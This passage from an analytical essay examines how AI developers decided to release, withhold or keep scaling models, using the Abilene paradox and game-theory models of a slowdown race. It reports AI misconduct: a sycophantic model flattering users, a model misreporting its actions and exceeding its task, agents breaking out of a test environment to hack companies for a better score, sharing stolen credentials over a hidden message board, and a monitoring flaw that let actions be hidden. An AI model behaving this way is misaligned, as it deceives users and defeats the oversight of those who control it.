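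This verdict would change if someone published both the reviewers' evaluation and the version that reached the senior leaders. If the leaders read a softened text and would have waited after reading the original, the launch would resemble Ozyx, where slanted reports reached the president, and Gennai would have acted as one of Janis's mindguards. It still wouldn't be an Abilene paradox among the reviewers, because they had spoken up. The leaders' private messages from March 2023 might show whether they were in one themselves, but their public statements can't.

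That month, Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry then about problems the company could fix later. Microsoft had launched its own chatbot in February, after ethicists and other employees had raised similar concerns. Schillace may have exaggerated for his colleagues' benefit, but it would be odd to write this if he secretly wanted to wait.

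Two employees said that ethics reviews of most Google products were almost entirely voluntary in 2023. At an AI summit in Seoul, Google later pledged to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of its safety evaluations, except where this would increase risk or disclose commercially sensitive information. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which developers usually summarise a model's tests. Google also did not answer whether the British or American government's testing institute had evaluated the model. Model cards describe how a model performed but seldom reveal whether the company's own reviewers advised against releasing it, so a complete one would not have settled the dispute over Bard.

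### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o was its first big chance to use its new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and some members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the tests to meet it, according to a Washington Post investigation that the Sun Journal reprinted. The testers compressed their evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had sent invitations to a launch party before the tests began, and one of the Post's three anonymous sources complained that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

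A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, told the Post that he had realised time would be short and had agreed a "fallback plan" in April with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. So although the invitation makes it sound as though OpenAI had made up its mind in advance, the tests would still determine which version came out. There would have been a launch to celebrate either way, which makes the party less reckless than it sounds but also suggests that the launch date was harder to change than the choice of model.

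OpenAI's representative said that the company had done the tests and that a week was enough to complete them, though he conceded that it had "squeezed" the timing. His team had rehearsed with "dry runs" and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for OpenAI's teams but said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. In its own summary, OpenAI rated GPT-4o low in three of the framework's four risk categories and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. The advisory group reviewed the evaluations.

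The Post reports that the employees expected the model to pass, so their complaints do not show that they opposed the release. Many were dismayed because OpenAI had treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that a model is safe may be angry at having only a week to check and still vote to launch it. The representative also held both views, insisting that his team had not skimped on the tests but adding that afterwards "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

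Hindsight is less of a problem for these accounts than for most of Harvey's evidence, because GPT-4o had not caused the kind of catastrophe it was tested for. But the sources spoke during a dispute about safety at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had co-led the company's team on long-term risks, had resigned days after the launch and written that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In June, several current and former employees had signed an open letter demanding the freedom to warn the public about risks. The Post also quotes William Saunders, a former research engineer, on "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but he had resigned in February, so he was describing a wider pattern rather than the week in question.

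Overruling is again the best explanation, although the employees seem to have objected more to the schedule than to the release. Their superiors knew about the complaints, but the release date did not change. It is unclear whether each employee who complained knew how many colleagues agreed, and that might have affected how hard they pushed.

A false consensus could more plausibly have formed in the Safety Advisory Group. Its members had little time, and most might have wanted another week while each assumed the rest had seen enough. The leaders had agreed to a fallback plan and might well have used it if the group had asked. A note of what each member thought in the days before the launch would show whether this happened. If most wanted to hold back the newest version and nobody said so, the decision would be an Abilene paradox among the advisers, even though the testers below them were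 complaining openly.

Held said that OpenAI would allow more time in future. But City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relays a later Financial Times finding that testers were getting days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. A current tester called this "reckless". OpenAI also rewrote the framework in April 2025, introducing the thresholds and reports it used in 2026. The new version dropped persuasion, the only category in which GPT-4o had scored above low. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who objected that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models that a developer has trained further), but was "overall happy" to see the update.

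Ten days after OpenAI issued that framework, it released a version of GPT-4o with further training, and soon regretted doing so. The dropped requirement probably made no difference, because the model's problem was that it flattered users, and the framework covers weapons and cyberattacks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

For each update to GPT-4o, OpenAI trained several changes separately and then combined them. In the April 2025 update, one change rewarded the model partly for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

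A candidate then went through four kinds of check. Automated tests measured areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users. Experts on the model's behaviour spent time talking to it, which staff called a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users.

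OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the A/B test seemed to show that users liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI writes that it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

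This account is unusually valuable because OpenAI admits in it that the company knew about its testers' unease before the launch and went ahead. It is a recollection, but OpenAI published it on 2 May 2025, only about a week after the launch. The company also wrote it for angry customers, and it omits some things that employees later told the New York Times.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reprinted from the Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) spoke to more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The version that did best in the A/B test was called HH internally. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, a measure that the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, considered important. A member of Model Behavior, the team that ran the vibe check, said the team had found HH off because it was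 too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI's post says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. It's unclear how this fits with a Slack channel about sycophancy. The channel might have been separate from the formal testing, or the people who wrote the post might not have known about it. The warning might also have become vaguer as it was passed up to managers. "Slightly off" is a mild way to say that a product will praise users' bad ideas, and people who give negative feedback tend to overestimate how clear they have been. If the testers thought they had objected and the managers thought they had heard a comment on style, the two groups misjudged each other even though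 nobody deliberately kept quiet.

The messages in that Slack channel from before 25 April would be better evidence than either account. They might show whether anyone with power over the launch was reading the channel, and whether any tester wrote that OpenAI should hold the update back. The testers disliked HH, but that does not show they would have blocked it. Turley oversaw the update, but neither account identifies who made the final decision. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on the day of the launch that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", but he would probably have posted something similar whatever he thought.

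An invented example shows how managers could understand their testers correctly and still make the wrong decision. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault in its manner. Testers say an update feels off 60 per cent of the time when it is faulty and 15 per cent of the time when it is sound. Their complaint therefore multiplies the odds of a fault by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, or a probability of about 31 per cent.

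Then the A/B results arrive, and users like the update. If the managers believe that users like 80 per cent of sound updates but only 20 per cent of faulty ones, they will divide the odds of a fault by four, which returns the probability to 10 per cent, where it was before the testers complained. But people enjoy flattery, and if users also like 80 per cent of flattering updates, the A/B result gives no evidence either way and the probability should have stayed at 31 per cent. OpenAI similarly said that its real A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to detect the problem.

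Everyone in the example says what they think. The managers know that the testers are worried, but they trust a measurement that cannot detect the fault. In the April launch, therefore, leaders most likely overruled the testers, sincerely thinking they had the better evidence.

OpenAI's reversal points in the same direction. The company finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April, and users began to complain right away. By Sunday it had decided to withdraw the update, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI changed its mind because of information about the model. In an Abilene paradox, learning what colleagues thought would have been enough to change the decision, and OpenAI already knew that some of the experts were uneasy.

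The decision could still fit the Abilene paradox if the product managers shared the testers' unease and each supposed that the good numbers had convinced everybody else. Unease is hard to mention in a meeting where every chart points upwards, and anyone who mentions it cannot show how strong it is. OpenAI's post uses "we" throughout, so readers can't tell from it whether the product managers shared the testers' unease.

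The testers' mild language may also have a simpler, technical explanation. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects on its behaviour. If the testers tried HH with different instructions, they may have judged a milder version than users received, in which case their language would have been accurate.

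The version that OpenAI restored, GG, was also flattering. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had acknowledged the fault in public, so nobody needed to guess whether colleagues had noticed it. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was available for less than a week, so the cases should not all be attributed to it. To the extent that flattery contributed to them, the decisions to release GG in March and keep it in April may have mattered more than the better-known release of HH.

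After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, which Anthropic had been running since 2022. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. But in October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. The announcement linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. A tester who thought the next update felt off could have cited the written promise, but her colleagues would also have had a target to meet.

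### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests Astra did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted task without checking back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*).

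Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved in "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. But she told the Wall Street Journal that it was worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to the Free Press Journal's summary of the report, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said. Her remark suggests that OpenAI weighed the improvements against the faults, but it doesn't show who weighed them or whether anyone argued for a release.

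The simplest explanation is that the tests produced bad results and the people responsible agreed on how to respond. But the same public statements could have followed a heated argument that the safety staff won, or an executive's decision that disappointed most of the product team.

They could also have followed from an Abilene paradox in reverse, in which most of the people involved would have released the model but each thought the others wanted to be careful. In July two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, another had got into an Australian health database, and Altman had just endorsed a call for slower development. An engineer who thought GPT-6.1 Astra was good enough might have been reluctant to say so that week. There is no evidence that this happened, but the decision to shelve the model does not prove that the staff said what they thought, since people can misjudge their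 colleagues in a cautious company as well as in a reckless one.

Comparing GPT-6.1 Astra with the flattering update is more informative. Both times, OpenAI's own staff noticed a problem before the launch. In 2025 they had only a sense that something was wrong, while every metric the company trusted looked good. In 2026 the metrics were bad, so nobody had to argue against a launch from a feeling alone. The decision also fits OpenAI's May 2025 promise to treat deception as a reason to block a release. But OpenAI may have become better at measuring problems without becoming more willing to act on concerns that no test captures, and such concerns might again fail to stop a launch.

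OpenAI also had less to lose by shelving its model than Google had by waiting in 2023. Google had no chatbot on the market to compete with ChatGPT. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before the announcement, and a spokesperson said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Outsiders were also watching closely, and OpenAI had paused some of its training. Because so much differed between the two cases, one can't tell how much of the decision was due to better procedures, better tests or a better moment to wait.

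The best explanation for the GPT-6.1 Astra case is an ordinary decision based on the evidence. This is less certain than the explanation that people were overruled in the other cases, because the public account comes mainly from one OpenAI official. A record of who favored the October launch before and after the test results came in would help test it. If most people had privately wanted to hold the model back but each believed the others were set on October, and one person's remark had revealed this, the case would be the first good example of an AI developer reversing course after discovering a false consensus.

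## Decisions to keep scaling, and the race between companies

A company that holds back one model can release another next month, but if it stops training better models altogether, its rivals may overtake it. A scaling decision therefore depends on guesses about other companies as well as about colleagues. By September 2026 the leaders of several AI developers were saying that the industry should slow down, while their companies carried on. This may have been an Abilene paradox, in which all the companies carried on although none of them wanted to. Or they may have had a conflict of interest, with each company keener for its rivals to slow down than to slow down itself.

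Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* took the second view. It explained that AI might be safer if everyone slowed down together, but any company slowing alone would risk defeat. This is true of a prisoner's dilemma, but also of situations that are much easier to escape. To tell them apart, we need to know what a company would do if it were sure its rivals would slow down.

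### Three games for two companies

Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The table ranks the four outcomes for a company from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Game | Both slow | It races alone | Both race | It slows alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Abilene version | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1, and each wrongly thinks the other would race regardless |

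Let r be one company's estimate of the probability that the other will race. In the prisoner's dilemma, slowing is worth 3(1 − r) + r = 3 − 2r on average, and racing is worth 4(1 − r) + 2r = 4 − 2r. Racing is better by 1 whatever r is, so both companies race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both slowed.

In the assurance game, if r is the probability that the rival races, slowing has an expected payoff of 4(1 − r) + r = 4 − 3r and racing has one of 3(1 − r) + 2r = 3 − r. Slowing is better when r is below one half, so a company in this position wants to slow down if it thinks its rival probably will too.

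The Abilene version has the same payoffs, but each company has misjudged the other. If each puts r at 0.7, slowing seems to be worth 1.9 and racing 2.3. Both therefore race and get 2 each, when they would have got 4 each by slowing.

Suppose the two chief executives meet and truthfully disclose their payoffs. In the Abilene version, each learns that the other would gladly slow down too. If they expect each other to act on this, r falls to almost zero, slowing is worth about 4 against 3 for racing, and the race ends. In the prisoner's dilemma, each learns that the other would take advantage of a slowdown. Even an executive who was certain that the other would slow down would still get 4 from racing and only 3 from slowing.

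Each company has to disclose to the other that it would rather slow down. If Anthropic learned that OpenAI wanted to slow down, but OpenAI still believed that Anthropic would race, OpenAI would race and Anthropic would have to race as well. Harvey's family had an easier problem, because a person who says she would rather stay on the porch risks an awkward moment, whereas a company that slows down first may lose its customers before it learns whether anyone is following.

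A company might also prefer racing to a slowdown that every company joined, perhaps because it thinks the danger is small or the benefits are urgent. It would then have no dilemma, and if its chief executive called for a slowdown, the call would be insincere.

### Waiting for the other company to stop

In issue 468 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarises *Racing to Ruin*, a more realistic model by researchers at MIT and Columbia. In the model, two firms keep improving a technology, and the further they take it, the greater the risk of a disaster that permanently wipes out both firms' profits. Each firm is either rational, and will stop once it hears that its rival has stopped, or of a type that never stops. Neither knows which type the other is.

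In *Racing to Ruin*, the outcome depends on trust, defined as how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. With low trust, the firms race until the disaster happens, even if both are rational, which is an Abilene paradox with a much worse outcome. With intermediate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster, and either course is stable once both expect it. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race for ever shrinks with the square of the odds that a rival is irrational, so cutting those odds tenfold would cut the chance roughly a hundredfold.

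Each firm would prefer to stop only after confirming that its rival has stopped, and faster news about the rival reduces the disadvantage of waiting. At intermediate levels of trust, more transparency between the firms can therefore remove the outcome in which both stop early, and only bring it back once detection becomes very fast. A partial inspection regime could do harm if it encouraged two companies that are willing to stop to wait for each other.

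### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic had promised to pause development unilaterally if its models turned out to have certain capabilities, but it softened the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Slowing alone is the worst outcome in all three games, so any company that expected its rivals to race would want to get out of an unconditional promise to stop. Getting out of one therefore doesn't prove that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's next move is similarly ambiguous. Axios reports that on 4 June it became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. A company in an assurance game would want this because it would make rivals' behaviour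 predictable. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want it, as long as somebody enforced it, because it gets 3 if both slow and only 2 if both race.

The February change may also have made other companies less willing to slow down. If a researcher at OpenAI had been counting on Anthropic to stop at a dangerous threshold, she now had reason to raise her estimate of r. Anthropic presumably softened its promise because it expected other companies to race, and the softer promise gave them more reason to expect Anthropic to race too. A mistaken belief about rivals could sustain itself this way, though we don't know that Anthropic's belief was mistaken.

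### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI did stop some of its training in 2026, but the immediate reason was that it had lost control of its own agents. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and hacked two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score. According to Clark's timeline, this began when one agent found that it could write files to Artifactory, OpenAI's internal software store, and left a note there for another agent. Soon so many agents were exchanging messages that the store stopped working. OpenAI deleted the messages, revoked the stolen credentials and patched the flaw. The agents then attacked OpenAI's infrastructure again, using their message board to share passwords and techniques.

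Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training, Axios reports. In August the company also paused parts of its work on Astra, its next model, over possible cyber risks. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing Astra six days later.

How much OpenAI gave up during these weeks is disputed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI kept training the same model that attacked Artifactory, when it could have gone back to a copy from before the attack. Clark repeats this claim but warns that he has no inside knowledge, and urges OpenAI to explain what it did. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI accepted a delay but kept the results of months of training that he thinks taught the agents to use the message board.

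In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. Some reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

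On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

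These pauses are poor evidence about which game OpenAI is in. A company whose agents keep escaping has its own reasons to stop, since it may have to pay for the damage and answer to regulators. It would probably stop for a few weeks whether it hoped for a general slowdown or wanted to win the race. The pauses do count against the idea that a leading company can't risk stopping at all. But 11 days is much shorter than six months, so they are weak evidence about whether OpenAI would accept a delay that long.

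OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. If that was the first public notice, a rival that wanted to match the pause could have kept its own training paused for three weeks after OpenAI had resumed.

There may also have been a false consensus inside OpenAI about how long to pause. In August Dan Shipper, chief executive of the media and software company Every, told Axios that there was "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers", who had found that the problem was more widespread than they first thought. But Shipper was an outsider, and he didn't say whether the researchers wanted a longer pause or knew how many of their colleagues felt the same way.

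### The leaders' statements

In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that the company was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. He said this was the only way to stay at the frontier, but he did not mean that greatly accelerating AI research was "the right collective action". He thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

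The pressure he described affects what OpenAI works on as well as how fast. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics by concentrating on it, but gives priority to self-improvement and automating alignment research. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, complained that competition was pushing the company towards the more dangerous of these skills.

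OpenAI published another post the same day, three days after it had begun releasing Astra. The company reported that its researchers now got 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI also stressed that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems" (Fortune, 2026), so by its own account it kept going because people chose to.

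Pachocki's strongest argument for quickly training smarter models was that the world needs them to defend against other dangerous AI. If every other company slowed down, there would be fewer dangerous new systems to defend against, and OpenAI would lose less by slowing down too. That makes Pachocki sound like a player in an assurance game. But criminals can already misuse existing models, and a slowdown would not prevent that.

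On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He said he had been persuaded by AI's much faster progress since about the summer, which he attributed to AI helping to build its successors, and by the attack on Hugging Face, in which he said the agents had behaved like a fanatical collective. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

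He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By September 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is describing his past views accurately, his position in 2023 was not an example of the Abilene paradox, because he wanted to keep scaling.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing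 commercial advantage", which suggests he thinks a company that slowed down alone would lose a lot.

Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. He promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the exception. ETV Bharat reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model over safety concerns.

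The men who endorsed "pacing" did not all mean the same thing by it. Musk's idea would affect decisions about release but not scaling, so a company could follow it while training ever more capable models for its own use. Amodei wanted capabilities to improve more slowly, though he specified that this did not mean halting training. A chief executive could therefore sincerely endorse "pacing" without realizing that another understood it differently.

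### What the agreement changed

By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly supported pacing. Before then, many of their employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", and Altman had told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. The leaders could hardly go on thinking that nobody else would admit to wanting a slowdown, whatever they had believed about each other in the spring. If the companies had been racing only because each misjudged the others, these statements should have had a large effect.

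The clearest change concerned outside evaluators. Amodei made a commitment, Altman matched it, and by November both companies were working with evaluators. This is expected in an assurance game when one side moves first and the other can see it. But evaluators do not slow anything down by themselves. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models less than three weeks after Altman agreed with Amodei, and nobody seems to have publicly offered to slow scaling if a rival did the same.

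One reason may be that a company can call for slowing down without committing to it. In all three games, a company that intends to race still does better if its rival slows (4 instead of 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, 3 instead of 2 in the others), so it has a good reason to praise restraint.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 0.7 probability that its rival would race regardless. It thinks a rival willing to slow down would call for pacing with probability 0.9, and a rival determined to race would do so with probability 0.8. If the rival calls for pacing, the company's estimate falls only to (0.7 × 0.8)/(0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9), or about 0.67. That is still above one half, so the company keeps racing. Suppose instead that the rival stops a major training run for six months and lets inspectors confirm it. If a willing rival would do this with probability 0.6 and a determined one with probability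 0.1, the estimate falls from 0.7 to 0.28, and the company slows down.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, questioned the statements, pointing out that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company that really wanted a joint slowdown would normally welcome audits of its rivals, even in a prisoner's dilemma, because audits make an agreement enforceable. OpenAI might still have had an innocent reason to oppose these bills, such as preferring one national rule to fifty different ones. If not, its lobbying suggests that it valued a joint slowdown less than its leaders said.

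Amodei may have taken a greater risk by speaking out. Some Anthropic investors wanted him to talk less about disaster, according to a report in The Information cited by Axios, though another investor called the company's warnings credible. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Anthropic had also confidentially submitted a draft filing for a share offering, and xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. A chief executive might prefer a joint slowdown to any other outcome while his shareholders would rather race. If he answers to them, the company's payoffs may be closer to their preferences than to his.

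A slowdown is harder to coordinate when there are more companies. Suppose a company has four rivals that decide independently, and any one of them can spoil a slowdown by racing. In the assurance game, the chance that all four slow must be above one half for slowing to be the company's better choice, so each rival must be at least 84 per cent likely to slow (0.84⁴ is about 0.5). After Zuckerberg's remarks, it would be hard to give Meta odds that high. This matters less if Alberto is right that Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that the others will struggle to catch up, because those two could then slow down considerably without being overtaken.

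Even companies that trusted one another might not know how to proceed, whereas Harvey's family could simply have stayed home and kept playing dominoes. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

### Rivals abroad

The US government did not want to help with a slowdown. President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said a few days earlier that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that "nothing else matters" if China pulled ahead on AI.

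Bessent made a claim about what another government wants, which is the sort of belief that can be wrong in an Abilene paradox. He also said that slowing alone would be a catastrophe, which affects how confident he would have to be of China's cooperation. If the value of slowing alone in the assurance game is s instead of 1, slowing is the better choice only if r is below 1/(3 − s).

| Value of slowing alone (s) | What it might stand for | Slowing pays if r is below |
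|---|---|---|
| −5 | A hostile rival gains a lasting lead | 0.13 |
| 1 | The company or country falls somewhat behind | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | The rival is too far behind to benefit much | 0.67 |
| 2 | Slowing alone is no worse than racing together | 1 |

For slowing down to be the better choice, someone with Bessent's fears would need to be at least 87 per cent sure that China would slow down too. In the last row, slowing down is better unless the rival is certain to race. Someone might be in that position if they thought an uncontrolled race would end equally badly whoever won.

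The case for slowing down depends heavily on how far behind China is. *America First* argues that only the United States can currently produce a frontier model, and discusses whether it could slow down unilaterally. Mowshowitz also thinks that America's lead is large. Axios, however, reports a fear among American companies and policymakers that Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) are closing the gap. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and that they have a substantial lead in computing power. That lead could be a reason to hurry, in order to protect it, or a reason to think there is time for a careful slowdown. Amodei seems to want some of each, since he supports pacing at home and restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

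The Global Times, a Chinese state-owned newspaper, called the proposal in his essay an attempt to hold back China's development and preserve American dominance. It is reasonable to suspect this of a rival who says everyone should slow down and also wants to cut off your supply of chips. A preference for mutual restraint is hard to convey to people who think the restraint is aimed at them.

Before the American and Chinese governments met in September, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued that they should use the talks to share their worries about losing control of AI and to begin discussing the pace of its development. At the meeting, they agreed to set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei later applauded. A hotline might slowly build trust, but it doesn't test whether either country would slow down if the other did. The two governments may still hold a false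 belief about each other that the San Francisco companies no longer hold, because neither government has plainly said what it would do if the other agreed to slow down. However, Trump said that he wanted to win, and if he meant it, the American side at least would not be racing reluctantly.

### After October

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published two months after his first essay, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. He repeated that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable".

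His request for a law fits a prisoner's dilemma better than an Abilene paradox. If the companies were racing because of a misunderstanding, they could stop once they cleared it up, and they wouldn't need a law. Companies need enforcement when at least one of them would break an agreement it sincerely wanted to make. But a law could also help in an assurance game with many players, where most would keep their word but nobody is sure about the rest.

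Mowshowitz argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a reply from early December, that both Anthropic and OpenAI were giving evaluators less access than they had promised. He attributed this to the expense and trouble of giving outsiders access, and to the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, evaluators may be unable to assure one company that a rival has slowed down. The companies would then have the partial transparency that *Racing to Ruin* warns about.

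Amodei encourages Anthropic's new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz worried that candidates might name a practice to seem a good cultural fit at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much job-seekers care about it. That would be a false consensus in favour of caution, though he thought its effects were usually good.

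Mowshowitz asked whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party. Amodei had objected to a pause on the grounds that authoritarian states might get ahead, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Only the first objection disappears if everyone stops, and Mowshowitz suspected that Amodei would oppose a full pause even then. If so, Amodei's public position on stopping matches his private one, and telling him that all his rivals secretly wanted to stop would not make him stop too. He has said, however, that he wants a slower pace. To find out whether he and Altman are failing to slow down because each misunderstands what the other wants, someone would have to ask each of them privately how many months of delay he would accept if the other accepted the same number, and what number he expected the other to name.

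## Ways to find out what a group privately thinks before it decides

A release committee could ask each member what they would choose and what they expect the others to choose. This would take about ten minutes. Harvey recommended a less formal method, in which one member tells the whole group what he really thinks.

### Speaking up in front of everyone

Harvey advises gathering the key people in one room rather than sounding them out separately or in small groups, because he thinks private talks among allies helped get the group into trouble. He says whoever calls the meeting should state a position first. In his sample speech, a manager admits that he has previously said the opposite, says he doesn't think the research project will work, and adds that he suspects others may feel the same "but I don't know". Then he asks where everybody stands.

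In this speech, the manager admits his own insincerity, so his colleagues can admit theirs without much embarrassment, and he leaves room for them to disagree. Harvey writes that if they all share the manager's doubts, the solution may be "almost absurdly quick and simple".

If they don't, he has started a real argument. Harvey thinks a well-managed argument can be creative, but he warns that the person who starts it may lose his job or the company of his colleagues. He also says people who spoke up were glad they had, whatever happened next. The man whose employer fired him for rocking the boat called it "the greatest day of my life". But Harvey learned this from people who had chosen to speak, and they were probably braver than those who hadn't.

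Colleagues also respond to the speech in front of each other, just after hearing one person's opinion. If the president of Ozyx had announced that the project was hopeless, a research manager who believed in it might have hurried to agree. A junior employee who gives the speech may instead get an awkward silence and wrongly conclude that no one agrees with her.

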